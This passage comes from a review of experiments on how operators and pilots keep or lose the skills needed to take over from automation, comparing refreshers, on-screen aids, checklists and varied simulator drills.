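The refresher added about 128 litres on average, with a confidence interval from 76 to 181. Stress had no significant effect on output, and it did not harm students without a refresher more than those with one. But it reduced the number of tank reports in both groups. Kluge and colleagues suggested that stressed people keep up their main task and neglect the secondary one. In a real plant, an operator who neglects a reading might miss a second fault.

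The stress ended before the students began operating the plant, and an unfriendly interview differs from an alarm that signals danger. The experiment therefore does not show that people would perform a well-practised procedure equally well in an emergency. The researchers recommended applying the stress during the start-up in future experiments.

After the first attempt, students started the plant four more times. The groups still differed on the second attempt, but from the third onwards their output no longer differed significantly. Students without a refresher had relearned most of the procedure by trying it again, without a manual. Relearning this way would be useful before a planned start-up, when an operator can practise on a simulator that morning, but not in a sudden takeover.

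### Knowing the procedure and being able to do it

In the stress experiment, students who had a refresher produced about twice as much gas on their first attempt as those who had none. On a written test of the procedure, they scored an average of only 1.27 points higher out of 54, which was not a significant difference. However, everyone took the test after five start-ups, so those without a refresher had a chance to catch up first.

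Earlier experiments on the same plant separated knowledge from skill more clearly. *Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two studies with 68 participants each. In the first, practice and a skill demonstration both preserved skill as refreshers, but the demonstration involved a higher mental workload. In the second, one group did symbolic rehearsal and another took a test of procedural knowledge. Both retained their knowledge of the procedure, but their skill declined moderately.

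Staff who keep up their knowledge of a checklist through reading and quizzes could therefore score well on the quizzes even after becoming slower or less accurate at the task itself. Kluge and Frank recommended choosing a refresher according to whether the task depends more on accurate knowledge or accurate skill, but takeovers often depend on both.

Operating a plant normally does not seem to preserve the skill of starting it up. Kluge (2016) described an experiment on this question in *Cognitive Readiness*, a talk to a Norwegian forum on human factors in control rooms. After training, one group returned for two 20-minute sessions of routine operation that never required a start-up, while another group stayed away. Both groups took the start-up test three weeks after training. Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for non-routine situations. This supports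 Bainbridge's argument that hours spent supervising a plant do not maintain the skills needed to take it over.

### An aid on the control display

Forgetting would matter less if an aid could supply each step when the operator needed it. The Bochum researchers built such an aid into the plant's control display and called the method gaze guiding, because it directs the operator's eyes to the next control. The display darkens except for the relevant valve or heater, a red-orange frame flashes around it, and a short text describes the step. In an example from Kluge's talk, the step is to enable a heater by switching it from manual to automatic and confirming with "OK".

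The aid appears only when the plant is ready for the next step and the operator has not carried it out in time. It disappears when the operator acts, and keeps returning until the step is done correctly. The operator does not have to search a manual or look away from the plant, and one who remembers the whole procedure may never see the aid.

The researchers tested the aid on the same three start-up tasks, with 40 students for each. Everyone had the usual initial training and no refresher. Two weeks later, half worked with the aid and half had no help.

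| Task | Mistakes with the aid | Gas output with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.169) |
| Contingent | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.372) |
| Parallel | Fewer (p = 0.032) | Higher (p = 0.008) |

Students with the aid made about as few mistakes as they had at the end of training. The test statistics imply that the aid accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in how much students' mistakes changed on the fixed task, 35 per cent on the contingent task and 12 per cent on the parallel task. This matches the prediction that aids reduce mistakes most when the steps always come in the same order.

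The results for output were less favourable than those for mistakes, which alone would have made the aid look successful on all three tasks. On the contingent task, students with the aid produced an average of 5.25 litres, whereas students in the refresher studies had averaged well over 300 litres in their best training attempts.

The most likely reason is that the correct steps came too late. The aid waits before prompting so that the operator has a chance to remember. Each forgotten step therefore delays the operator by the length of that wait, plus the time to read the text and find the control. If, for example, this adds five seconds to each of the nine actions in the fixed sequence, the start-up takes 45 seconds longer. A student who finished in 95 seconds during training, with 85 seconds of the window left, would now have 40 seconds left.

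The contingent task leaves even less room for delay. It has four more steps and a decision between them, and a student who chooses the wrong ending may produce nothing even if every earlier step was correct. In Frank and Kluge's refresher study, students with no refresher used an average of 231 of the 240 seconds on this task. If an aid adds pauses, a student can get nearly every action right and still run out of time before producing any gas.

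The parallel task had the same 240-second limit, but students had to remember when to switch from one sequence to the other. The aid could prompt them about either sequence, which may explain why output improved. The lack of a significant improvement on the fixed task is harder to interpret, because the researchers analysed only 36 students and could have missed a moderate benefit.

The researchers suggested making the prompts appear earlier, which would save time but give operators less chance to recall steps themselves. A printed checklist has no built-in delay, and an operator could read ahead during the four waits in the sequence, so it might be faster than this aid for someone who can keep their place in the list. The results for the on-screen aid are not enough to determine how well a printed list would work.

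### Comparing the aid with practice

The refresher and aid studies almost certainly used the same students as their comparison group. The Bochum researchers recruited 100 students for each task between October 2014 and December 2015. The refresher analysis used 80 of them and the aid analysis used 40, so 20 students must appear in both. Only the group with neither a refresher nor an aid fits both designs.

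Sharing one no-refresher group has the advantage of making the practice group and the aid group close to two arms of one experiment. However, it also means that the two sets of results do not independently confirm how much students forget. If the shared group happened to be unusually forgetful, both practice and the aid would look better than they are. On the parallel task, the researchers excluded six students with no refresher from one analysis but nobody from the other, so the overlap is not perfect.

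With that caution, the results suggest that practice and the aid have different strengths. On the contingent task, the practice group produced an average of 106 litres and the aid group about 5. The aid seems to have been better at preventing mistakes. Students with the aid stayed near their training level. In the refresher studies, group averages were between 0.11 and 0.27 at the end of training, and the practice groups' averages were between 0.26 and 0.35 at the later test. This comparison is indirect, and small differences between the groups could change the size of the gap.

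This difference affects where an aid could replace a refresher. An aid may protect better when a wrong valve setting would be dangerous and the operator has half an hour, but the results favour practice when the operator has four minutes and has to choose between branches. An organisation could also provide both, since a practised operator would trigger fewer prompts and lose less time to them.

In *Exploring the usefulness of two variants of gaze-guiding-based dynamic job aids*, Kluge, Greve and colleagues (2014) tested 46 people on a fixed start-up procedure after either three weeks or six months without performing it. One version of the job aid put a spotlight on the relevant control, and the other also gave information about the step. People tested after three weeks did better than those tested after six months, whichever version they used. The length of the gap was the best indicator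 of how much skill they had lost.

The version with more information gave no measurable advantage. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten how to operate the interface. An instruction to set a valve to 1,000 litres an hour is little use to someone who has forgotten that clicking on the valve opens a window for entering the number. The researchers concluded that after long gaps, people need to know how to use the interface as well as have the aid.

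The experiment compared two versions of the aid, so it does not show how much either one helped. People without any aid might have done far worse after six months. But it shows that an aid cannot keep performance constant as the gap grows. It also supports the claim that a checklist works only with practice, at least practice in using the controls. Short sessions on the controls might be enough for a slow, fixed procedure and would take less time than rehearsing all of it, but none of these experiments tested this.

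### A car manual against a simulator

Unlike any of the plant experiments, a driving experiment included people who had only read about the task. It concerned cars that drive themselves in some conditions, letting the driver do something else until the car asks for help. *Get ready for automated driving using Virtual Reality* (2018) points out that drivers have limited time to respond and need to do it properly from the first ride.

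Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of preparing drivers for automated cars: a user manual, a fixed-base driving simulator, and a training programme in a virtual-reality headset. They assessed the drivers on a test drive in a more advanced simulator and collected their views in questionnaires.

Training in one simulator may make people more comfortable in another, which would give both practice groups an advantage that might not carry over to a real road. Several of the researchers worked for the car maker PSA, which could have an interest in showing that virtual-reality training works.

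A manual read before driving also differs from a checklist used during a failure, because a driver with only seconds to respond cannot consult the manual and has to rely on memory. The comparison therefore tests whether reading can replace hands-on preparation when the response has to be fast. It does not show how an untrained person would manage a slower task with a checklist in front of them.

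## Simulator tests of emergency checklists

Airline pilots train regularly and use checklists on every flight, so they need less from a checklist than the students at the simulated plant did. They will nearly always have one, so an airline mostly needs to know whether a better checklist would make them faster or more accurate. Researchers test this by making aircraft systems fail in a flight simulator and timing the pilots' responses. Most of these experiments compare one checklist with another, so they show how much the design matters but not how much worse pilots would do without a checklist.

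### Shorter lists and system diagrams

In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested 12 two-pilot crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. All 24 pilots were current on the aircraft, and the captains averaged 27,000 flying hours. Each crew handled one failure with the standard displays and a different failure with new ones. They had interactive checklists on a tablet both times.

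The new displays included synoptic pages, which are diagrams of the aircraft's systems that showed what had failed. Standard checklists give this information in notes, so the researchers could delete the notes without removing any steps. This shortened the airspeed checklist by half and the hydraulic checklist by a quarter, and moved important steps closer to the start.

In the hydraulic failure, a leak drained one of the aircraft's two main systems. Warning lights came on about 90 seconds after the leak began, and the handbook had a checklist for exactly this failure. All 12 crews identified the failure correctly. The six crews with the new displays finished the checklist in a median of 4.7 minutes and made no errors. The other six, with the standard displays, took a median of 8.0 minutes, and one of them did not check the landing-distance table.

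The other failure was a blocked pitot tube during the climb. The left-hand display showed the speed rising too high, and an overspeed warning sounded continuously. The automatic thrust reduced power in response to the false reading, so the aircraft slowed down. After about ten seconds, crews saw a message that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed. The only step in the checklist for that message was to refer to the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which crews had to find themselves. They finished it in a median of 2.5 minutes with the new displays and 6.6 minutes with the standard ones.

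Several changes could explain this improvement. The step for comparing the airspeed displays had moved from the second page to the first. The diagram also showed which display had failed and what pitch and power to set, so crews did not have to work out values from a table. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from one another, or from the effect of practice, because every crew used the standard displays for its first failure and the new ones for its second. By the second failure, the pilots had spent longer in the simulator, had used the tablet in an emergency and had reason to expect another failure.

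Five of the six crews with the new displays declared an emergency after the airspeed failure, compared with two of the six with the standard displays. Etherington and colleagues called this difference significant, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. Pilots' workload ratings did not differ reliably between the new and standard displays in either failure, although several pilots said afterwards that the new displays had made their work easier.

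The one crew that had the new displays but did not declare an emergency believed the overspeed warning and descended before looking at the diagram or the checklist. The descent took the aircraft over its real speed limit and delayed the start of the checklist. Etherington and colleagues observed that crews who acted from memory first were slower to start the checklist, and that those who first called air traffic control were interrupted more and took longer to finish. A better checklist could not help crews until they turned to it, and what they did before then depended on their training and habits.

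The researchers also criticised the standard airspeed procedure, which they said pilots struggle with even after airline training. It gives one set of pitch and power values and soon after gives another, without explaining the change or telling pilots to let the aircraft settle in between. With the autopilot off, one pilot also has to fly by hand throughout. A pilot who understands the procedure can fill in what it leaves out, but one who relies on the text alone may start chasing the airspeed.

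### Letting software carry out the steps

Software can also save time by carrying out some of the steps. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) presents a checklist that moves switches once the pilot presses a button. It leaves the pilot any step that the aircraft cannot sense, that is irreversible, or that needs both pilots to agree. The pilot sees only the remaining steps, but can open the full list.

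At Delft University of Technology, six airline pilots used this checklist and six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist. Each pilot handled an electrical failure, which brought up 12 checklists within seconds, and a hydraulic leak, which had one main checklist. They had to answer radio calls but did not have to fly the aircraft.

The automated version reduced the median time spent on checklists from 12.1 to 8.3 minutes (31.3 per cent) for the electrical failure and from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes (42.0 per cent) for the hydraulic leak. These figures exclude time that pilots spent on other things, such as thinking about the failure. When the researchers included that time, the reductions were 27.7 and 31.0 per cent, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.087 and 0.115). Linskens and colleagues considered the narrower measure better because it isolates the checklist. For a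 takeover, the total is more useful, since thinking also uses up the time window.

Even the narrower result is uncertain. The published p-values, 0.033 and 0.046, match a one-sided test, which checks only whether automation makes pilots faster. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it slows them down, would give about 0.07 and 0.09. The groups also differed in age and experience. Pilots with the automated checklist were 35 years old on average, compared with 44 in the other group, and included two captains rather than four. Younger pilots may simply have been quicker on the simulator's touchscreens.

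Pilots with the automated checklist also took about half as long to decide where to land, but there is no sign that they chose better. After the hydraulic leak, two of the six pilots in each group chose the riskier of two airports. It had only one usable runway, and if the landing went wrong, the aircraft could not raise its landing gear again to fly elsewhere.

After the electrical failure, pilots had to land at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest one offered only an area-navigation approach, which some airlines do not permit after this failure. Neither version of the checklist covered this restriction, so pilots had to think of it themselves. None of the 12 considered whether they were still allowed to fly the approach, including those whose own airlines forbade it.

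Workload and awareness of the situation did not differ reliably between the groups, but all participants wanted more feedback on what the automation had done. This resembles Bainbridge's problem on a small scale. A pilot who has watched a progress bar instead of moving each switch may have to check how the aircraft is configured. Linskens and colleagues did not examine whether pilots would rely too heavily on the automation or lose the skill of working through a checklist. An airline that automated its checklists to save training might have to restore some of that training to prepare pilots for the automation stopping partway through.

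### Reading while flying by hand

A pilot who is alone when the autopilot disconnects has to fly and read a checklist at the same time. The Royal New Zealand Air Force's training aircraft, the T-6C Texan II, has no autopilot and often carries only one pilot, so a pilot flying it alone has to do the same whenever something fails. The aircraft also needs constant small corrections to stay level, which makes long glances at a handbook risky.

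*Digital vs Paper-Based Checklists in High Performance Single Pilot Aircraft* (Barron, 2022) compared an aircraft's 250-page paper handbook with an app on a tablet strapped to the pilot's leg. The app used the handbook's wording but marked the current step with a coloured box and had a menu for finding checklists. Barron had developed the app himself, so he was not a neutral judge of it. He randomly assigned 20 pilots, from students to senior instructors, to the handbook or the app, keeping the groups similar in experience.

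Each pilot handled two failures in a simulator. In one, the landing gear would not come down, and the checklist was long and branching. In the other, an avionics computer failed while the aircraft was in cloud, and the checklist was short and linear.

Pilots found the right checklist much faster with the app than with the handbook. App users took an average of 17 seconds to find the landing-gear list and 14 to find the computer list, compared with 56 and 69 seconds for handbook users. One pilot spent 138 seconds looking for the computer list in the handbook. Once they had found the list, the groups did not differ reliably in how long they took to complete it. For the computer failure, completion took an average of 210 seconds with the app and 204 with the handbook.

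The app did not clearly help pilots fly more accurately either. In the landing-gear scenario, handbook users kept within a narrower altitude band, averaging 200 feet compared with 311 for app users. That result is doubtful, because the checklist required pilots to manoeuvre the aircraft to shake the gear loose, and Barron had to cut those periods from the data. In the computer scenario, app users strayed beyond five degrees of bank less often, 2.6 times on average compared with 6.0, but the groups did not differ reliably in altitude, heading or pitch. Barron thought the tablet's position on the leg was partly to blame, since pilots had to look down from their instruments to read it. Some handbook users held the book up near the instruments, although this left them only one hand for everything else.

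The largest difference was in how well pilots kept their place in the checklist. Barron recorded handbook users losing their place 17 times and doing a step out of sequence eight times, but recorded neither error among app users. The absence of sequence errors is puzzling, because he excluded one app user's landing-gear results for completing the checklist out of sequence. He excluded another's because the pilot had selected the wrong checklist. These exclusions make the app look somewhat better than it was.

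App users rated their workload lower than handbook users did, with a median of 3 compared with 5 on a ten-point scale. However, the app introduced a new kind of error. Pilots forgot to mark a step as complete eight times, and they could not choose a branch until they had gone back and marked every earlier step. They had only two minutes to get used to the app before the test, and Barron expected a short training course to solve most of these problems. Even a well-designed aid therefore requires some practice, though much less than a simulator session.

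The experiments by Etherington, Linskens, Barron and their colleagues covered six failures. The table shows how long pilots took with each kind of list. The times are not directly comparable between studies. Barron reports averages, which include the time spent finding the list, while the others report medians. Linskens and colleagues count only the time spent on the checklists.

| Study and failure | Standard list | New list |
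|---|---|---|
| Etherington: hydraulic | 8.0 min | 4.7 min |
| Etherington: airspeed | 6.6 min | 2.5 min |
| Linskens: electrical | 12.1 min | 8.3 min |
| Linskens: hydraulic | 5.4 min | 3.1 min |
| Barron: landing gear | 16.0 min | 12.0 min |
| Barron: avionics computer | 4.5 min | 3.7 min |

Even the fastest entry is two and a half minutes, so these lists suit failures that leave the aircraft flyable while the crew works through them. Crews have to keep it flyable by means other than the lists.

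### When the list leads the wrong way

Some pilots in these experiments followed a checklist competently and still went wrong because the checklist, or the warning that led them to it, did not fit the situation. According to Barron, a 2017 human-factors review found that eight out of nine pilots read the T-6C's landing-gear checklist completely and still followed it to the wrong conclusion. That checklist sets out its steps in a single sequence even where the pilot has to choose between branches.

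The same text could still confuse pilots when it was on a screen. One step in the app told pilots to use the emergency extension checklist if they could not lower the gear handle. A line break separated "gear" from "handle", and one pilot read the instruction as being about the gear itself. The gear was stuck, so the pilot went to that checklist, which was the wrong one because the handle moved normally. Every pilot in the experiment had trouble with confusing wording in one version or the other. Some skimmed or skipped the notes to get back to flying.

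Knowledge of the aircraft could make up for a poor checklist. The landing-gear checklist included manoeuvres to force the gear down, which cannot work when the fault is electrical. Some pilots worked out that the fault was electrical and correctly skipped the manoeuvres. A pilot without that knowledge would have had to carry out every step or guess which ones to omit.

Electronic checklists that open automatically save pilots from searching for the right one, but they depend on the aircraft's diagnosis. Etherington and colleagues describe a simulator session in which the pitot probes of two recently certified aircraft types failed one after another. Neither aircraft alerted the pilots to the first failure, and one gave no message after the second. After the third, that aircraft displayed a caution that the standby airspeed display had failed, although that display was the only one still correct.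 The automation stayed engaged and followed the false speed, and in a descent it kept adding power until the aircraft exceeded its design limits. A checklist linked to that caution could have led the crew to distrust the only correct airspeed display.

A pilot can detect this kind of error by comparing the displays with each other and with what the aircraft is doing. Etherington and colleagues suggest that experienced pilots learned to do this early in their careers, on systems that failed more often. Newer pilots have had fewer chances to learn it because equipment has become more reliable. Manufacturers have responded by adding some of these comparisons to the airspeed checklist, but the checklist helps only if the crew already suspects that the airspeed reading is wrong.

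### Text, pictures and flow charts

The way a list presents the same steps can also make them easier or harder to follow. *Dataset of evidence based instruction forms for human error reduction* (Hammann, Krause and Feldhütter, 2020) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Munich in which 93 people used the autopilot to land a passenger aircraft in a simulator. They were firefighters and university students, so few had probably flown an airliner before. They followed written text, pictures or a flow chart, each covering the same 14 steps, such as setting the flaps, entering a heading and lowering the landing gear.

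The dataset gives the time each person completed each step, with gaps where there is no time. The table counts these gaps for the first 49 people in the dataset.

| Instructions | People | At most one step missing | Three or more missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Flow chart | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Text | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Nobody who worked from pictures had more than one gap, whereas about a third of the others had at least three. Pictures may have worked better because they can show a beginner which control to use and what to do with it. The plant operators who had been away for six months seemed to lack the same knowledge.

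A gap in the record probably means that the person never completed the step, but the dataset does not define gaps. The counts also leave out 44 people, and including them could change the pattern. Someone with a complete record may still have landed badly because they did some steps too late.

Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether a list can replace initial training. Of the 49 people, none of them airline pilots, 38 have a recorded time for at least 13 of the 14 steps. The task suited written instructions very well because the steps came in a fixed order, the autopilot kept the aircraft under control, and nothing had failed. A passenger who had to land an airliner this way would also need someone to confirm that the autopilot was working and that the instructions were right for that aircraft and runway.

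### Doctors on a simulated flight

Doctors who respond to emergencies on airliners are a useful comparison, because they are skilled people in an unfamiliar setting. They know how to examine a patient who has fainted, but they may not know what to tell the cabin crew, or that the airline has doctors on the ground they can consult. *Impact of an Electronic App on Resident Responses* reports a randomised trial in which doctors in training, some of them with the help of an app, handled two simulated in-flight emergencies. The researchers scored them on a list of actions they should have taken.

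When a passenger fainted, doctors with the app completed 58.0 per cent of the actions, compared with 49.8 per cent for those without it. When a passenger was short of breath, they completed 56.1 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant, but the doctors with the app still missed more than 40 per cent of the actions in each case.

The app also changed which actions the doctors took. Doctors with the app contacted medical support on the ground sooner and asked the flight attendants for help more often. Doctors without it more often examined the heart and lungs and rechecked vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and in the breathlessness case they also took the first vital signs sooner. The app seems to have been most useful for tasks specific to the aircraft, while drawing some attention away from tasks the doctors already did well. An overall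 score doesn't show this trade-off, which would matter a great deal if a doctor failed to recheck a patient's pulse while it was failing.

A checklist could have the same effect on an operator taking over from automation. The operator may start to treat the list as the whole job and stop watching the instruments that experience would have led them to watch. Barron's pilots sometimes did the opposite, skipping parts of the list to keep flying. Deciding when to look up from a list and when to go back to it is a skill, and operators can only learn it by using the list while also controlling a system.

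### The missing comparison groups

The pilots in the cockpit experiments were either qualified on the aircraft or learning to fly it. None of the experiments had a group with no checklist, and none compared pilots who had practised recently with pilots who had not, so they cannot show whether a better checklist would let an airline train its crews less often. The Munich experiment had participants from outside the profession, but no trained group for comparison.

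The cockpit experiments were also small. Barron calculated in advance that he needed 26 pilots per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference. He had ten per group, which lowers the chance to about 40 per cent. The other two experiments had groups of six and could detect only very large differences. Where these studies found no reliable effect on workload or flying accuracy, they may have missed a moderate one.

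Airlines could fill part of this gap using the recurrent simulator training their pilots already attend, often after months without practising a given emergency. An airline could test crews on a failure at the start of a session with the standard checklist, a better one or none at all, then repeat the failure at the end to see how much practice had improved each group's performance.

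## Simulator tests of drilled practice

Airline pilots usually know in advance what will fail in a simulator check, because regulations call for standardised scenarios. Emergency drills tend to be similarly predictable. A pilot who does well can carry out an expected drill, and airlines assume that the same pilot will also cope when a failure comes without warning or looks different. If that assumption is wrong, airlines would lose less than they think by replacing some of those drills with checklists, and might gain more by changing the drills.

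### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator on three emergencies that pilots practise in training: a stall (the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change of wind) close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

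*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots in a simulator test responded correctly to emergencies presented as they are in training. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that they also took longer to respond to the surprising versions and carried out the procedures less correctly.

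These pilots knew what to do, since they did it correctly when the emergency took its usual form, so a list of the steps would not have given them what they lacked. Geven's explanation was that routine drills do not teach pilots to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take. Williams added that predictable training gives pilots no chance to practise staying calm and focused.

The poorer performance could also have come from startle, a reflex to a sudden stimulus, or from surprise, the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used sudden, loud or threatening events to elicit startle, and rare or puzzling ones to elicit surprise. Casner and his colleagues took no physiological measurements, so they could not distinguish between the two. Either can be dangerous. According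 to a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

The experiment shows a weakness in pilots with the usual training. It had no group trained differently, so it cannot show whether better drills would have helped.

### Predictable against varied practice

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, made that comparison in 2018. They trained 20 airline pilots, in two groups of ten, on a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that few of them knew well. The pilots practised handling asymmetric thrust, in which one engine produces more power than the other and the aircraft tends to turn and roll towards the weaker side. The rudder and ailerons, the movable surfaces that steer the aircraft and control its roll, can counter this only above about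 80 knots. Below that speed, adding power on the good engine makes the roll worse.

Both groups flew 14 short exercises: six engine failures on take-off, four engine failures near the runway and four rudder failures. The predictable group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and flew nearly identical runs one after another. The varied group heard only that something would fail, and found out what it was after the first run of each pair. The type of failure changed from pair to pair, and its timing, the side it affected and the weather also varied. Each group spent about 30 minutes flying.

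The main test used a different airport with a shorter runway. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem, but never both together and never through to a landing. To land safely, they had to work out that slowing down in the usual way would make them lose control of the roll.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
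|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

A difference this large in successful landings would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.002). Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse. The varied group did not notice the engine failure any sooner. Pilots who identified it took about 22 seconds on average after varied practice and 21 after predictable practice. The varied group's advantage seems to have come from understanding how the failure would affect the landing, and that group rated the events as easier to understand.

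Two control tests helped rule out other explanations. In one, flown before the main test, the displayed airspeed began to fall below the true speed as soon as the aircraft left the ground. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, which was not a significant difference. Asymmetric thrust played no part in this fault, so neither group had practised anything that would help. If varied practice had simply made pilots better at coping with surprise, the varied group should have done better here too, although a test with nine usable results per group could have missed a moderate benefit. In the other control test, pilots landed with the rudder fixed, before and after practice. Both groups' handling improved by a similar amount, as expected after equal time at the controls.

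The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show whether surprise, variety or the alternation of failures mattered most. Only the varied group had to speed up partway through the runs near the runway. This may have taught them directly how speed affects control, which they needed to know in the main test. Three members of that group had lost roll control during practice and so had already experienced the danger, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

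During practice, the varied group took longer to identify failures, particularly rudder failures, because nobody had told them what to expect. An instructor or airline that judges training by how smoothly practice goes could therefore choose the predictable training, which prepares pilots less well.

### Practising diagnosis

Pilots can also practise diagnosis by working out a failure for themselves. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) compared three amounts of help for this kind of practice among 45 private and commercial pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments but not trained on a specific airliner.

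An autopilot has many modes, and each depends on particular sensors. A blocked pitot tube, for example, disables the mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed but not the one that holds altitude. The pilots had to work out which part had failed and choose the most capable modes that did not depend on it.

During two hours of training, every group practiced five failures twice each. The control group learned the fault and the solution before the first attempt. The unguided group had to find the solution themselves, while the guided group had to find it with the help of two hints. For example, about half a minute after the failure, an instructor might ask whether the pilot could find the current heading, and later whether the pilot had looked at the other screen. All the pilots knew the solution before the second attempt.

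The test followed straight after training and contained four new failures and two practised ones. Pilots in the guided group diagnosed 74.3 per cent correctly, compared with 51.4 per cent in the unguided group and 48.6 per cent in the control group. The guided group did significantly better than each of the others. The unguided group, who had trained without help, and the control group, who had been told the answers, did not differ reliably.

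Exploratory training may have made participants faster, though. The two exploratory groups took about 121 to 125 seconds on average to find suitable modes, compared with 152 seconds for the control group. The unguided group's advantage over the control group was significant, but the guided group's just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

All three groups scored about the same on a multiple-choice test of how the autopilot works, so a written test alone would have missed the difference in practical performance, as with the refreshers at the simulated plant. But the guided group's advantage in diagnosis was no larger for new failures than for practised ones, contrary to what van Leeuwen and colleagues had expected. Two hours of training was also too little for some pilots, who had trouble choosing the right mode even before anything failed.

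### How stall training changed

US and European authorities strengthened their training requirements after two crashes in 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo in February and Air France flight 447 in June. Slides from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, describe how the Colgan crew did not notice their speed falling and the pilot pulled back when the stall warning came unexpectedly, although recovery requires lowering the nose. Simulator standards had focused on the approach to a stall, up to the point where the stick shaker vibrates the control column in warning, as *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* notes of a Boeing 737 model. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a circular on preventing and recovering from upsets (departures from normal flight), and the new requirements include practising stall recovery in a simulator. In Europe, a 2013 safety bulletin from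 EASA accepted that instructors might ask pilots to ignore some stall warnings so that they could practise the harder control movements, and in 2015 the agency proposed rules on training for loss of control. Both authorities also moved towards making training for startle and surprise mandatory.

These requirements created a problem for instructors, because pilots should respond to the first sign of a stall but can practise recovering from a full stall only by letting the aircraft enter one. Some training experts worried that pilots who deliberately fly past the warnings in a simulator might respond more slowly to real ones.

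In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this question with 40 airline pilots. Half of them slowed the simulated aircraft until it reached a chosen stage of the stall, then recovered. The other half began each exercise with the simulator frozen at that stage and had to recover as soon as it started moving. This second group was told the stage and had time to look at the instruments first. In half an hour of training, each pilot completed 12 exercises, six at low altitude and six at high.

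A gust then caused an unexpected stall during a climb, while the pilots were looking away from the main display to change an autopilot setting. Pilots who had flown past the warnings in training took an average of 2.36 seconds to respond, and those who had started from a frozen scenario took 2.49 seconds. There was no sign of the slower response the experts had feared.

Each method seemed to prepare pilots for a different part of the takeover. In a test of six situations, four pilots from the frozen-start group mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall, while none of the pilots who had flown into the stall themselves did. Watching a stall develop may have helped the second group to recognise one, but the overall difference in recognition was not quite significant (p = 0.072). That group's average rating of time pressure rose from 46.5 out of 100 before training to 66.3 in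 the surprise test, while ratings in the frozen-start group hardly changed. Choosing when a failure happens may prepare pilots poorly for one whose timing they cannot control.

Landman and colleagues examined many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They recommended using both methods and adding surprise to the exercises that require an immediate response. Their fuller account for the FAA, *Negative transfer of training* (2022), reports that stall recovery improved across nearly all measures after training. But because every pilot had trained, some of the improvement may have come from taking the test again.

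### Training on an instrument that fails

Practice can also teach people to rely on something that later stops working. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, asked 181 psychology students to run a simulated juice factory. They had to mix liquid from two tanks and produce as much juice as possible without overheating the mixture. The screen showed the temperatures both as colours and on gauges.

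Each student practised with only one of these displays. The researchers then explained the other and told the students to switch to it if they had trouble. In some groups, one display began to show falsely cool temperatures halfway through each round. A student using that display would keep adding liquid that looked cool and see the mixture get hotter.

The table shows the share of students in these groups who completed a round without overheating the mixture.

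| Practised with | Round | Practised display failed | Other display failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1 | 6% | 60% |
| Colours | 3 | 36% | 70% |
| Gauges | 1 | 23% | 70% |
| Gauges | 3 | 50% | 70% |

When the display they had not practised with failed, students did about as well as those who had no failure. When the display they had practised with failed, most could not complete the first round, even though the correct temperatures were on the same screen. Many still had trouble two rounds later.

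A smaller experiment timed each decision made by 36 students. They did not slow down after the failure, as they might have if they had been trying to work out which display to trust. Those whose practised display failed added less liquid with each round, which delayed overheating but did not solve the problem. The Boeing 757 crew of 1996 likewise never flew by their back-up airspeed display.

The experiments suggest an easy change to drills: making the usual instrument fail during practice so that people have to use the other one. Explaining the back-up and telling people when to use it, as a checklist might, was not enough in these experiments. They do not show that these students would have done better without training, because everyone practised and nobody practised with both displays.

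### Urgent events and unfamiliar aircraft

How much practice a pilot needs may also depend on how urgent the failure is. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave 27 pilot trainees two unexpected events in a simulator of the Cessna 172, a single-engine aircraft they knew well. In the less urgent event, two instruments failed for 30 seconds while a back-up remained available, and in the urgent one, a tailwind caused a stall. The researchers measured how far each trainee strayed from the assigned heading, altitude and speed.

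The average error was 0.064 for the instrument failure and 0.073 for the stall, a significant but fairly small difference. Part of it may be unrelated to the trainees' skill, because a stall takes an aircraft away from its assigned speed and altitude however well the pilot responds. Anxiety was about the same after both events, and higher than before the experiment.

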